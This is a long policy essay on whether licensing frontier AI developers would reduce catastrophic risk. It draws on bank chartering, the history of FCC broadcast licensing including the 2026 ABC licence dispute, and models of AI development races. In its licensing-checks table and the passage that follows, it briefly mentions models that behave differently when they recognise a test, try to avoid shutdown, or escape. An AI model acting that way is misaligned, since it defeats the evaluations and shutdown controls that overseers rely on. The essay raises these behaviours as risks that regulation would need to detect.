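In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was new, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument, mainly that reckless developers won't apply. As training gets cheaper, more people can do it without permission, and monitoring them all would take extraordinary powers. They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and conclude that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

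Training costs have kept falling. DeepSeek's V3, released less than two years after GPT-4, was at least as capable and cost a small fraction as much to train. But a delay of a few years may still be worthwhile if developers and governments use it to improve their defences, and the most capable models still need enormous computing budgets. The argument from falling costs is strongest against a licence with a fixed threshold, which would cover more and more developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

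Narayanan and Kapoor also want many academics, companies and charities to build and examine advanced models, because they expect outsiders to find more faults. Guha and colleagues also worry that licensing would make it harder for users to expose harms. The banking surveys give this some support, since outside monitoring was associated with fewer bad loans. But a licence could require developers to give outside testers access, which would meet much of the objection without allowing unrestricted training.

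Some supporters of regulation accept that officials don't yet know enough to write a detailed test. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting with broad requirements, such as that a system must be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers meet them. Detailed rules would follow as knowledge improved. They assume that regulators, despite limited expertise, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at prescribing those practices in advance.

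That is plausible, and bank examiners assess managers in roughly this way. But there are few frontier developers to compare, and they may all be careless in the same way, so "adequate" could come to mean whatever the incumbents already do. A newcomer with a different and better method might then fail the test.

### Capital, and what AI has instead

Bank regulators can judge applicants by at least one good measure, capital. Officials can verify it quickly, it absorbs losses whatever their cause, and DeYoung's results link it to survival. AI regulators would have no equivalent, because a developer can hold plenty of money and still train a dangerous model, and no reserve would cover the damage from a catastrophe.

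| What the regulator checks | Can an official verify it before the firm starts? | Evidence that it predicts trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's capital | Yes | New banks with more capital after one year failed less often |
| A bank's lending plan | Only on paper, since the bank may depart from it | Heavy construction lending went with failure, but only became visible after opening |
| A developer's protection against theft | Largely, by trying to break in | No statistics, but the test resembles the threat |
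| A developer's shutdown procedure | Largely, by practising it | None for a model that tries to avoid shutdown |
| A forecast of a model's abilities | No | Past forecasts have missed sudden jumps |
| Tests of the finished model | No, the model doesn't exist yet | Results may change when the model recognises a test |

Evidence about which AI developers prove unsafe will accumulate slowly. Lee and Yom could look for patterns because 133 banks had failed. An AI regulator can't wait for that many catastrophes, and would have to learn from near misses such as escapes, thefts and failed shutdowns, which developers would have to report honestly.

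Until then, a regulator's most reliable checks would be security and shutdown drills, which test the developer and can be done before training. But officials might come to rely on whatever is easiest to check. Under free banking, any clerk could confirm that a bank had deposited its bonds, yet those bonds caused many of the banks to fail.

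## Who received broadcast licences and how the power to renew them was used

For 70 years, federal officials chose among applicants for American broadcast licences using a "public interest" standard that Congress never defined. Licence holders had to satisfy the same officials every few years to renew. Broadcasting therefore provides a long record of how regulators use entry licensing when the standard for holding a licence is vague.

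### How first use gave way to licences

Before 1927 a broadcaster usually got a frequency by using it first. The Department of Commerce issued licences under the Radio Act of 1912 to minimise interference, and in the early 1920s it protected stations already on the air from newcomers. In 1926 a federal court ruled that Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, could not punish a station for moving to a frequency he had not assigned to it. That July Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing the rules. Almost 200 new stations opened over the next seven months, many on frequencies that other stations were using.

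Some of the older stations went to court, and the *Chicago Tribune* persuaded an Illinois judge to stop another station from interfering with its own, WGN. If other judges had agreed, the first user of a frequency would have had something close to a property right in it. Before that could happen, Congress passed the Radio Act of February 1927, which made every station apply to a new Federal Radio Commission for a temporary licence. The commission could grant a licence only if the station would serve the public interest.

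The commission inherited more than 700 stations, far more than could broadcast at once without interference. In 1928 Congress told it to share out licences equally among five regions, and that autumn it moved most stations to new frequencies. It set aside 40 of the 96 channels for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night, when radio signals travel furthest. Hundreds of smaller stations had to share the other channels, often at lower power or for only part of the day.

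Most of the protected channels went to commercial stations that were already large, many of them affiliates of the NBC or CBS network. The commission reasoned that a well-equipped station with varied programmes served more people than a "propaganda station", its term for one run by a church, a union or a college. Farmers far from any city could indeed hear only powerful stations. But the policy also suited the biggest firms. Drawing on the historian Robert McChesney, Hazlett (1998) concludes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that these firms steered the commission towards protecting established stations at the expense of newcomers, many of them non-profit. About half of the college stations on the air in 1927 had closed by the early 1930s, though the Depression would probably have closed some of them anyway.

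### Why Congress gave licences away

Congress could have let first users keep their frequencies, or sold the frequencies to the highest bidder. Economists and historians still disagree about why it did neither.

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the legislators were wrong to conclude from interference between stations that officials must choose the broadcasters. He pointed out that two farmers would also interfere with each other if they planted the same field, and that governments prevent this by enforcing property rights and letting people buy and sell land. He thought nobody had seriously considered doing the same for frequencies.

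This may be true of 1927, but it does not explain why the system lasted. A committee of the American Bar Association proposed charging for licences that year. The Federal Radio Commission drew up a list of fees in 1929, and the House of Representatives passed a fee bill in 1932. A law student, Leo Herzel, proposed auctions in 1951. From the 1970s, presidents of both parties asked for the power to charge for licences, and Congress kept refusing until 1993.

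Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, explained the law as a bargain between broadcasters and politicians. Under a first-use rule, a newcomer could have claimed any empty frequency, and the government would have had little say over what stations broadcast. Licensing protected existing stations from new rivals and gave politicians influence over a medium that could help or end their careers. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the 1927 Act, recalled that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public interest standard.

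In 2003 the historians David Moss and Michael Fein argued instead that legislators rejected private ownership of frequencies mainly because they feared a few companies would control what the public heard. Parts of the Act fit this reading. It barred companies that had monopolised radio from holding licences, and required a station that gave airtime to one political candidate to offer the same to the others.

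The two accounts can both be partly right, because many legislators voted for the Act and the industry may have supported it for its own reasons. Evidence from later decades favours Hazlett. The economist Harvey Levin found that licensing mostly raised broadcasters' profits and did little to make programmes more diverse or worthwhile. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of VHF stations, the main kind of television station, were rent from the licence. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC (which replaced the radio commission in 1934), once championed the system but later called it a failure at renewal. The policy may still have begun with honest intentions, but Congress kept it for decades after its results were known.

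### Choosing a broadcaster by hearing

When several applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC held a comparative hearing. Each applicant submitted plans for its programmes, finances and equipment, and its lawyers questioned the others' witnesses. A hearing officer recommended a winner, the commissioners decided, and the losers could appeal to the courts. From 1965 the FCC gave most weight to whether an applicant owned newspapers or other stations, and whether the owners would work at the station themselves.

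The licence was free, so the winner got its whole value. Suppose a channel is worth $10 million and five equally good applicants want it. Each has a one in five chance of winning, so each could sensibly spend up to $2 million on lawyers, engineers and consultants. Together they might spend the full $10 million competing for the channel, with no benefit to viewers, which economists call rent-seeking.

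In 1958 Richard Mack resigned from the FCC after a congressional committee found that he had taken loans from a lawyer lobbying for the winner of a Miami television channel. FCC commissioners faced a temptation similar to that of New York legislators granting bank charters, because they were giving away something valuable under a test loose enough to justify almost any choice.

The FCC also had little evidence for its tests. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out the preference for owners who would run their own stations, which the FCC had used for 28 years without showing that such owners did a better job. A winner could also sell the station after a year. The FCC had to approve the sale, but it did not compare the buyer with other candidates.

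### Lotteries and auctions

In the early 1980s the FCC had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award, two in each of 734 local markets. It chose the firms for the 30 largest markets by hearing, but was unwilling to hold hundreds more hearings and switched to lotteries. Congress had allowed lotteries but had refused the FCC's request to hold auctions.

To enter, a firm had to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a phone network. Hazlett describes how companies known as application mills formed to produce the necessary engineering plans and financial documents for anyone who paid. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for the remaining 1,408 licences, or about 280 for each. Applicants spent an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

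Entering the lottery for a rural licence was a good bet. By one estimate the rural licences were worth about $10 billion in 1990, or nearly $12 million each, so a one in 280 chance of winning one was worth about $42,000. The FCC allowed each citizen only one entry per market, which is presumably why applicants did not spend even more. Many winners had no intention of running a phone company and quickly sold their licences to firms that did, and the Treasury got none of the sale price.

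In 1993 Congress allowed the FCC to auction licences, but only new ones and only for services that charge subscribers. The first auction, for ten nationwide paging licences, raised $617 million in five days in July 1994. By April 1996 the FCC put the total from all its auctions at more than $20 billion. Only about $9 billion of that came from sales that had closed, so the rest must have been bids in sales still under way, mostly in one reserved for smaller firms. That auction closed in May at $9.3 billion, but the FCC had let the winners pay in instalments, and some went bankrupt instead of paying. Even so, the Treasury collected billions of dollars that it would not have received under a lottery.

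Broadcasters had kept their industry out of the 1993 law. Their trade association argued that stations served the public in return for their frequencies. After the 1993 court ruling, the FCC had no lawful way to compare applicants for new stations, so it stopped holding hearings. Congress ordered auctions for new commercial stations in 1997, and the FCC held the first in 1999. Most of the valuable television channels had been taken long before, and their owners kept them without bidding. Existing television stations also received a second channel for digital broadcasting at no charge. The FCC valued these channels at $11 billion to $70 billion in total. Stations had to give one channel back after the switch to digital, which most completed in 2009.

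| Method | Main use | Who got the value of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Radio stations until 1927 | The first users |
| Comparative hearing | All services from 1927; broadcasting until the 1990s | The winners, minus what all the applicants spent |
| Lottery | Cellular licences, 1984–89 | The winners, who often sold at once |
| Auction | Most other new licences from 1994, new commercial stations from 1999 | The Treasury, when bidders paid |

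### Renewal expectancy

Until 1996 anyone could apply for an existing station's channel when its licence came up for renewal, and the FCC then had to hold a comparative hearing. In 1969 it took a Boston television channel from the owner of the *Herald Traveler* newspaper and gave it to a challenger. Other broadcasters were alarmed and asked Congress for protection. The FCC responded in 1970 with a policy of renewing a station's licence, without comparing the station with its challenger, if its service had been substantial and had no serious faults.

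A federal appeals court struck down the policy in *Citizens Communications Center v. FCC* (1971) because the law entitled challengers to a full hearing. The court still allowed the FCC to give an incumbent a large advantage for superior service.

The FCC then reached much the same result case by case. In *Central Florida Enterprises v. FCC*, a challenger wanted the channel of a station in Daytona Beach, Florida. The challenger was ahead on both of the FCC's main tests because it owned no other media and its owners planned to help run the station. The incumbent had moved its main studio without permission, and companies related to it had committed mail fraud. The FCC renewed the licence anyway, citing the station's good service. The appeals court rejected that decision in a 1978 ruling that became final in 1979, because the FCC had not properly explained how it weighed these facts. The FCC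 renewed the licence again with a fuller explanation, which the court accepted in 1982. The judges noted that the FCC had yet to find that any incumbent television station should lose such a contest.

These cases produced a preference for incumbents, known as renewal expectancy, which has a reasonable justification. Few owners would invest in a newsroom if a rival with better promises could take the licence three years later, and the FCC can learn more from a station's record than from a newcomer's plans. Some challengers also applied only so that the incumbent would pay them to withdraw, until the FCC limited such payments in 1989. But the more weight a regulator gives to past service, the harder it is for a better newcomer to win the licence. Congress ended contests between incumbents and challengers at renewal in 1996.

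Incumbent broadcasters hardly ever lost their licences. According to Hazlett, the government has revoked only a handful of the many thousands of radio and television licences it has issued and renewed. When the FCC reviewed its radio rules in 1979, it could name just one station that had lost its licence because of what it broadcast.

The eight television stations that ABC owns have held their licences since the 1940s and 1950s and have never been refused renewal, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Given the licence terms over that period, that makes roughly 120 renewals in a row. The figure slightly overstates how safe a typical licence is, because ABC would no longer own a station that had lost its licence.

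The exceptions to routine renewal were extreme cases. WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, lost its licence in 1969 after years of keeping Black viewpoints off the air. The FCC had wanted to renew the licence, but an appeals court overruled it. This is probably the best example of the renewal power protecting the public.

### The licence as a bond

Hazlett explains why broadcasters were quick to do what the FCC wanted even though it almost never took a licence away.

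He compares the licence with a contract the brewer Coors once had with its wholesalers. Coors beer spoiled if a wholesaler handled it badly, and the company could not cheaply inspect every warehouse. So it gave wholesalers unusually profitable territories and kept the right to end their contracts at any time. A wholesaler who cheated risked losing years of high profits. Economists call profits used in this way a forfeitable bond. A valuable bank charter encourages caution in the same way, but the broadcasting regulator can use the threat of losing a licence to secure whatever behaviour it likes.

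Even a small risk of losing its licence can deter a station from airing a programme. Suppose the licence is worth $400 million, and a programme that angers the FCC raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point. Airing the programme then costs the station $4 million on average, probably more than the programme earns in advertising. A hearing would add large legal bills even if the station won.

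Hazlett argues that this arrangement suited politicians because the First Amendment stopped them from writing such demands into law. In 1969 the Supreme Court let the FCC make broadcasters give airtime to people they had criticised, a rule it would not have allowed for newspapers, because far more people wanted licences than could have one. In 1974 an appeals court allowed the FCC to consider a station's choice of music, relying on the fact that broadcasters paid nothing for their channels. An auction would have weakened both arguments, which may be why politicians who wanted influence over programmes opposed it. Regulators could get their way through speeches and private hints, a practice the industry called "regulation by raised eyebrow".

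In the mid-1970s the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, wanted less sex and violence on television in the early evening. He said formal action would raise serious First Amendment problems, and instead met and telephoned the network heads until they adopted a "family viewing policy". A district court found that Wiley had forced the policy on them in violation of the First Amendment. An appeals court set that judgment aside without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that the FCC's action had not been definite enough for the courts to step in, so Wiley's informal approach protected the pressure from review.

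President Nixon's interest in the *Washington Post*'s television licences was purely political. In September 1972, while the paper was investigating the Watergate break-in, a White House recording captured him telling aides that it owned television stations and would have to get their licences renewed. Within months several groups, some of which included his associates, challenged the licences of the paper's two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both licences after an expensive fight.

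### ABC's eight stations in 2026

Relations between ABC and the second Trump administration were bad from the start. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed four complaints about the content of news programmes, saying the agency should not act as an "arbiter of truth in journalism". The new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations but not the one against a Fox station. In March he opened an investigation into whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, broke FCC rules against hiring discrimination.

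That September, after the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks that angered the administration, Carr said of the companies that broadcast Kimmel's show, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. In March 2026 Carr warned that stations broadcasting what he called fake news about the conflict with Iran had "a chance now to correct course before their license renewals come up".

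On April 27, 2026 Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day the FCC ordered all eight of ABC's stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, though their licences were not due to expire until between December 2028 and August 2031. In the two-page order, the FCC gave possible "unlawful discrimination" as its reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). According to the Knight Institute's *Institute Files Joint Comment to FCC on Early License Renewal Order*, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years, and had never done so for all of a network's own stations.

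On July 16 ABC chose not to broadcast Trump's prime-time address live. Trump said during the address that ABC and NBC should lose their licences for this, and Carr later said the FCC would take ABC's decision into account in its review. ABC did stream the address online, which it says it would not normally have done, and it admits that it had considered the risk of retaliation. ABC wrote this account for a lawsuit, but streaming the address is the kind of small concession that Hazlett's theory predicts.

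ABC and Disney sued on August 18. They argued that the FCC was punishing them for their programmes and that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext. Disney had already answered more than 600 requests and handed over more than 13,000 pages of documents. ABC also argued that the law does not let the FCC grant a renewal so early. If that is right, the review could only go against the stations or last for years.

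In its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the FCC instead said that the investigation was a year old, that Disney's answers had been inadequate, and that a long-standing rule allowed the agency to call in a licence early to help an investigation. It said it would renew the licences if the stations met the legal test, and argued that only an appeals court could review its orders. Carr said the agency had not yet decided anything (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*).

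Carr has also defended the review in terms close to Hazlett's. He told an interviewer that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people", getting free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars in return for operating in the public interest (Noveck, 2026, *Jimmy Kimmel feud with Trump escalates to ABC suing the FCC*). Most broadcasters accept that they have such duties, but object to letting the chairman decide what the duties were after a programme has aired.

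On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, ordered the FCC to halt its early review of ABC's licences. She found that ABC was likely to win on its First Amendment claim and wrote, "This is not a close case." According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), she reasoned that the possible loss of a licence was serious enough to deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness from speaking freely. She also refused to dismiss the lawsuit, as Lindsay (2026) reports in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*.

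*Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that the judge declined ABC's request to forbid the FCC from using any other formal or informal pressure on the network's programmes, because ABC had not specified the future threats. The agency can therefore still signal its disapproval informally. The FCC called the ruling against it "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said it expected to win in the end. The ruling is preliminary, and neither side appears to have won a further decision or filed an appeal by early December.

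TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, opposed the review of ABC but told the FCC that it should bring an ordinary enforcement case if it had evidence of illegal hiring. In such a case, the agency would have to name the rule ABC had broken and seek a proportionate penalty. In a renewal review, it can collect complaints of every kind while the whole licence is at stake.

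The courts protected ABC fairly well. The review lasted almost seven months, and the judge stopped it about three months after the network sued. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, called the agency a "paper tiger" after the ruling (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). But Disney, which owns ABC, is one of the largest media companies in the world, and a small station might have dropped the programme instead of suing. Nobody can count the programmes that broadcasters dropped for this reason, or the banks whose founders never applied for a charter.

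### What carries over to AI

The FCC's record is useful evidence about how officials treat applicants and licence holders. It can't show whether licensed AI developers would be more careful, because broadcast licensing was never a safety regime.

AI licensing would mostly avoid the problem of choosing among rivals, because AI does not depend on a limited supply of channels as broadcasting did. If Congress limited the number of licences anyway, developers would have reason to spend heavily on lobbyists and lawyers, as applicants for television channels did. An auction would bring that money to the government instead, but it would pick the richest developer, who might not be the safest.

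The record of political pressure on broadcasters applies more directly to AI. An AI model answers questions about politicians for millions of people, so an official who dislikes the answers has much the same motive to put pressure on its developer as one who dislikes a comedian has to put pressure on a broadcaster. The federal government has already held back AI models without publishing a test for their release. A regulator with the power to end a developer's licence could go further, and might not need to make an explicit threat.

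A developer might also find retaliation harder to prove than ABC did. ABC could point to public statements about Kimmel and to an order issued a day after one of them. A regulator could delay a developer's licence by citing secret test results or the risk of cyberattacks, and a judge would be reluctant to second-guess either. According to ABC's complaint, Justice Neil Gorsuch used the FCC's threats over Kimmel in a June 2026 opinion as an example of what a powerful agency could do to a business that the White House disliked.

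However, an AI regulator would have less excuse for a vague standard. According to Hazlett, the "public interest" stayed vague partly because the FCC could not constitutionally spell out what it wanted broadcasters to say. Most safety conditions, such as protecting a model from theft or being able to shut it down, do not concern speech. A law could state them exactly, and a court could check whether the developer had met them. If the law also required developers to serve the public interest, officials would have the same freedom that the FCC has had.

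The threat of losing a licence may also work better for political purposes than for safety. An official can watch a programme the night it airs, or read a chatbot's answer to a political question within seconds, but a skipped safety test leaves no such trace. A developer that feared for its licence would therefore have a stronger reason to avoid annoying officials in public than to finish tests that nobody would check.

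Renewing almost every licence, as the FCC did, would do more harm in AI than in broadcasting. When the FCC renewed a mediocre station's licence, the result was mediocre television. If an AI regulator renewed licences as readily, developers would learn that they would not lose theirs for carelessness alone, and the main argument for licensing over ordinary conduct rules would no longer hold. An AI regulator would be tempted to renew for the same reasons as the FCC. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on data centres will argue that it needs to count on keeping its licence, and a newcomer will have only promises to set against the developer's record.

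The cellular lotteries also show how easily applicants can pass a test that consists of paperwork. Every entrant had to show that it could build a phone network, and application mills supplied the documents to people who had never thought of running one. A safety plan is easier to copy than an engineering plan because it need not fit a particular town, and an AI system could now write one in minutes.

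## Whether fewer frontier developers would mean less catastrophic risk

Even if a regulator resisted political pressure and judged applicants well, licensing would lower the chance of a catastrophe only if a smaller or better protected group of developers were safer as a group. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot count failures as they did for banks. They rely instead on arithmetic and on models of races between developers, and the probabilities in both are illustrative assumptions.

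### Counting developers

If each of five developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). With three developers, it is 3.0 per cent.

This assumes that the remaining three behave as before. If protection from rivals made them careless and raised each one's risk to about 1.7 per cent, the total would be back at 4.9 per cent. If protection made them more careful and cut each one's risk to 0.7 per cent, the total would fall to 2.1 per cent. The bank studies give some support to both possibilities. Banks shielded from new rivals failed less often in the small towns of the 1880s, but loan losses fell when states let banks compete more widely, and the average of all the pooled estimates was close to zero. If that average holds for AI developers, having fewer of them would reduce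 the risk a little, and protecting them from rivals would make almost no difference.

An American licence would not reduce the number of developers abroad. Suppose five American developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two foreign developers each have a 2 per cent chance, and these risks are independent. The total risk is then 8.7 per cent. Licensing only three of the American developers would lower it to 6.8 per cent, which cuts the American part of the risk by about two-fifths but the world's risk by only about a fifth. If the excluded firms' customers and engineers then moved to the foreign developers, and this raised the risk of each from 2 to 3 per cent, the total would return to 8.7 per cent.

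A licence is also unlikely to cut the number of developers from five to three, because incumbents would probably get one. It would mostly slow the entry of new firms. If three firms are at the frontier now, a new one joins every four years on average, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe within eight years is about 27 per cent. Halving the rate of entry would lower that to about 24 per cent, because most of the risk comes from the three existing firms.

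Developers' risks are probably not independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so one unnoticed flaw could affect them all. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the extreme case, where either all of them cause one or none does, the total risk is 1 per cent however many developers there are.

### Why a race can make each developer less careful

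The argument for fewer developers is stronger if each extra rival also makes the others less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out when this happens.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing to a rival. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

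Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, the cut raises the chance of a disaster by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

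or s = 1 if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but cutting corners still buys the same extra chance of winning. When μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, three choose a safety level of 0.67 and five choose 0.4.

The table gives the chance of disaster for these and other cases, always with e at 0.5.

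| What each team knows | Role of skill | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | Small (μ = 1) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | Small | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | Small | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's skill | Large (μ = 6) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | Large | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | Large | 8% | 12% | 19% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it makes one less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams take risks then, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When every team's skill is public, the leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is, and adding teams usually shrinks its lead.

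Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams that know more about each other's abilities are often more dangerous. This would count against any licence that made developers publish what their models can do. A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), supports disclosure instead. Armstrong's teams choose their speed once, but Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leader's abilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms can hide their progress for a while, each can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, so an understanding to hold back is harder to keep. Because real developers watch and respond to each other, this model is the better guide on disclosure.

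Fudenberg and Koh also find that having only two firms does not guarantee restraint. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing is no longer stable. At levels in between, either can happen.

### What the 2026 models say about the number of firms

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competition between developers from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of becoming the market leader but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one developer would destroy the value of all of them.

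A developer in this model accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, set at 0.075, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer's speed causes only one Nth of the hazard, so each developer undercounts the danger it adds. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If the industry chose one speed for all developers, the required reduction would be 0.25 points, because no developer could gain a lead by going faster.

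| Who sets the speed | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, each for itself | 28 months | 53% |
| Three rivals, each for itself | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five rivals, each for itself | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under one rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under one rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would race at that speed. The comparisons between rows are therefore more useful than the percentages. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. A common speed limit that delays development by at most a year lowers it by 28 points and leaves all three in business. If the chance at full speed is 25 per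 cent instead, the unlimited rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent.

Gan's basic model assumes that extra developers add danger only if somebody goes faster, so the rise in risk from two developers to five comes entirely from racing. If each developer instead carries a fixed amount of danger, the total still rises with their number. Making all three developers spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, instead of 5, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because they take computing power away from customers and use it to race faster.

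Secrecy could matter as much as the number of developers. Gan calculates that if every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed they would choose if they decided together. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would read the findings too, so this result is a weak basis for policy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the most direct academic case for limiting entry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms moves the whole industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm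 than good.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm believes that its rivals' race has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which the firm would lose 100. If the firm joins, that chance rises to 22 per cent, but it gets a one in four chance of a prize worth 60 if no catastrophe happens. Its expected loss is 20 if it stays out. Joining raises the expected loss from catastrophe to 22 but adds expected winnings of 0.78 × 0.25 × 60, or 11.7, so the net loss is 10.3. The firm therefore joins, although it would have been better off if nobody had raced.

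In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Extra resources can go partly to safety in a market with few firms, but they make matters worse in a crowded one. A regulator has no obvious way to tell which kind of market it faces.

These models all rely on a large reward for being first. An essay in Lawfare questions whether that reward exists, because rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and AI products have few of the network effects that let an early leader keep its customers. If it does not, developers have less to race for, and limiting their number achieves less. On Gan's figures, if a head start were half as decisive, three developers would carry a 49 per cent risk, slightly less than the table gives for two. But developers may race because they believe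 the reward exists, even if they are wrong.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, which can leave the market with too few entrants. When being first pays well, they release too early instead, especially if their technologies are similar.

A firm's position in the race may matter more than the number of rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. A licence that kept out a struggling newcomer would remove a firm strongly tempted to cut corners, but one of the licensed firms would still be last. The participants were playing a game, though, and real companies may behave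 differently because they have lawyers, employees and a reputation to consider.

### Licence value and very rare disasters

A valuable licence might still make the remaining developers careful, since they would have more to lose, but it is much less effective against rare disasters than against ordinary failures. In the earlier example, a firm could earn 4 a year by playing safe or 6 if a gamble succeeded, and its licence had to be worth 14 to deter a gamble that failed one time in ten.

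Now suppose that cutting corners brings the same extra profit but ends in disaster only one time in a thousand. By the same formula, the licence must then be worth

(0.999 × 6 − 4) / 0.001 = 1,994,

or about 500 years of safe profit. Protection from rivals made the licence in the example worth only 20, about a hundredth of what is needed.

A licence worth 20 deters this gamble only if the gamble fails at least one time in 13. It can deter a gamble that fails one time in a thousand only if the gain is less than about 0.6 per cent of the year's profit. Skipping a month of tests to release ahead of a rival would often be worth more than that.

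The owners also don't count the harm to everybody else, which would be far larger than in an ordinary failure. If the disaster would do outsiders 100,000 of damage, the gamble costs them 100 a year on average and earns the firm about 2. Raising the value of the licence from 20 to 40 would hardly change the firm's choice.

Removing rivalry would not solve this problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster. If full speed raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and safety research can keep up with only half that speed, holding back lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Even two firms that cooperated perfectly would then prefer to race unless racing carried at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of the harm to society.

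A careless firm would not necessarily learn from experience to stop taking risks. If it took a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster every three months for ten years, it would have a 96 per cent chance of avoiding one. Its managers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tests they had skipped were unnecessary.

Supporters of licensing reasonably reply that a regulator can withdraw a licence before any disaster, when it finds a skipped test or a badly protected model. In the example, a licence worth 20 is enough to keep a firm careful if cutting corners carries a 10 per cent chance each year of losing it. If competition has reduced the licence's value to 10, that chance must be 20 per cent. Catching firms twice as often therefore deters carelessness about as much as doubling the value of their licences, without keeping anybody out of the market. Both approaches work only if firms believe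 that the regulator would end their business over a small breach, which the FCC hardly ever did.

Owners also fear the disaster itself, since it could kill them and their families. This fear probably restrains some founders and engineers. It would restrain them without a licence too, so it supports licensing only if protection from new competitors lets them act on it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why founders and engineers might not act on it otherwise: stopping makes a firm little safer if its rivals keep racing.

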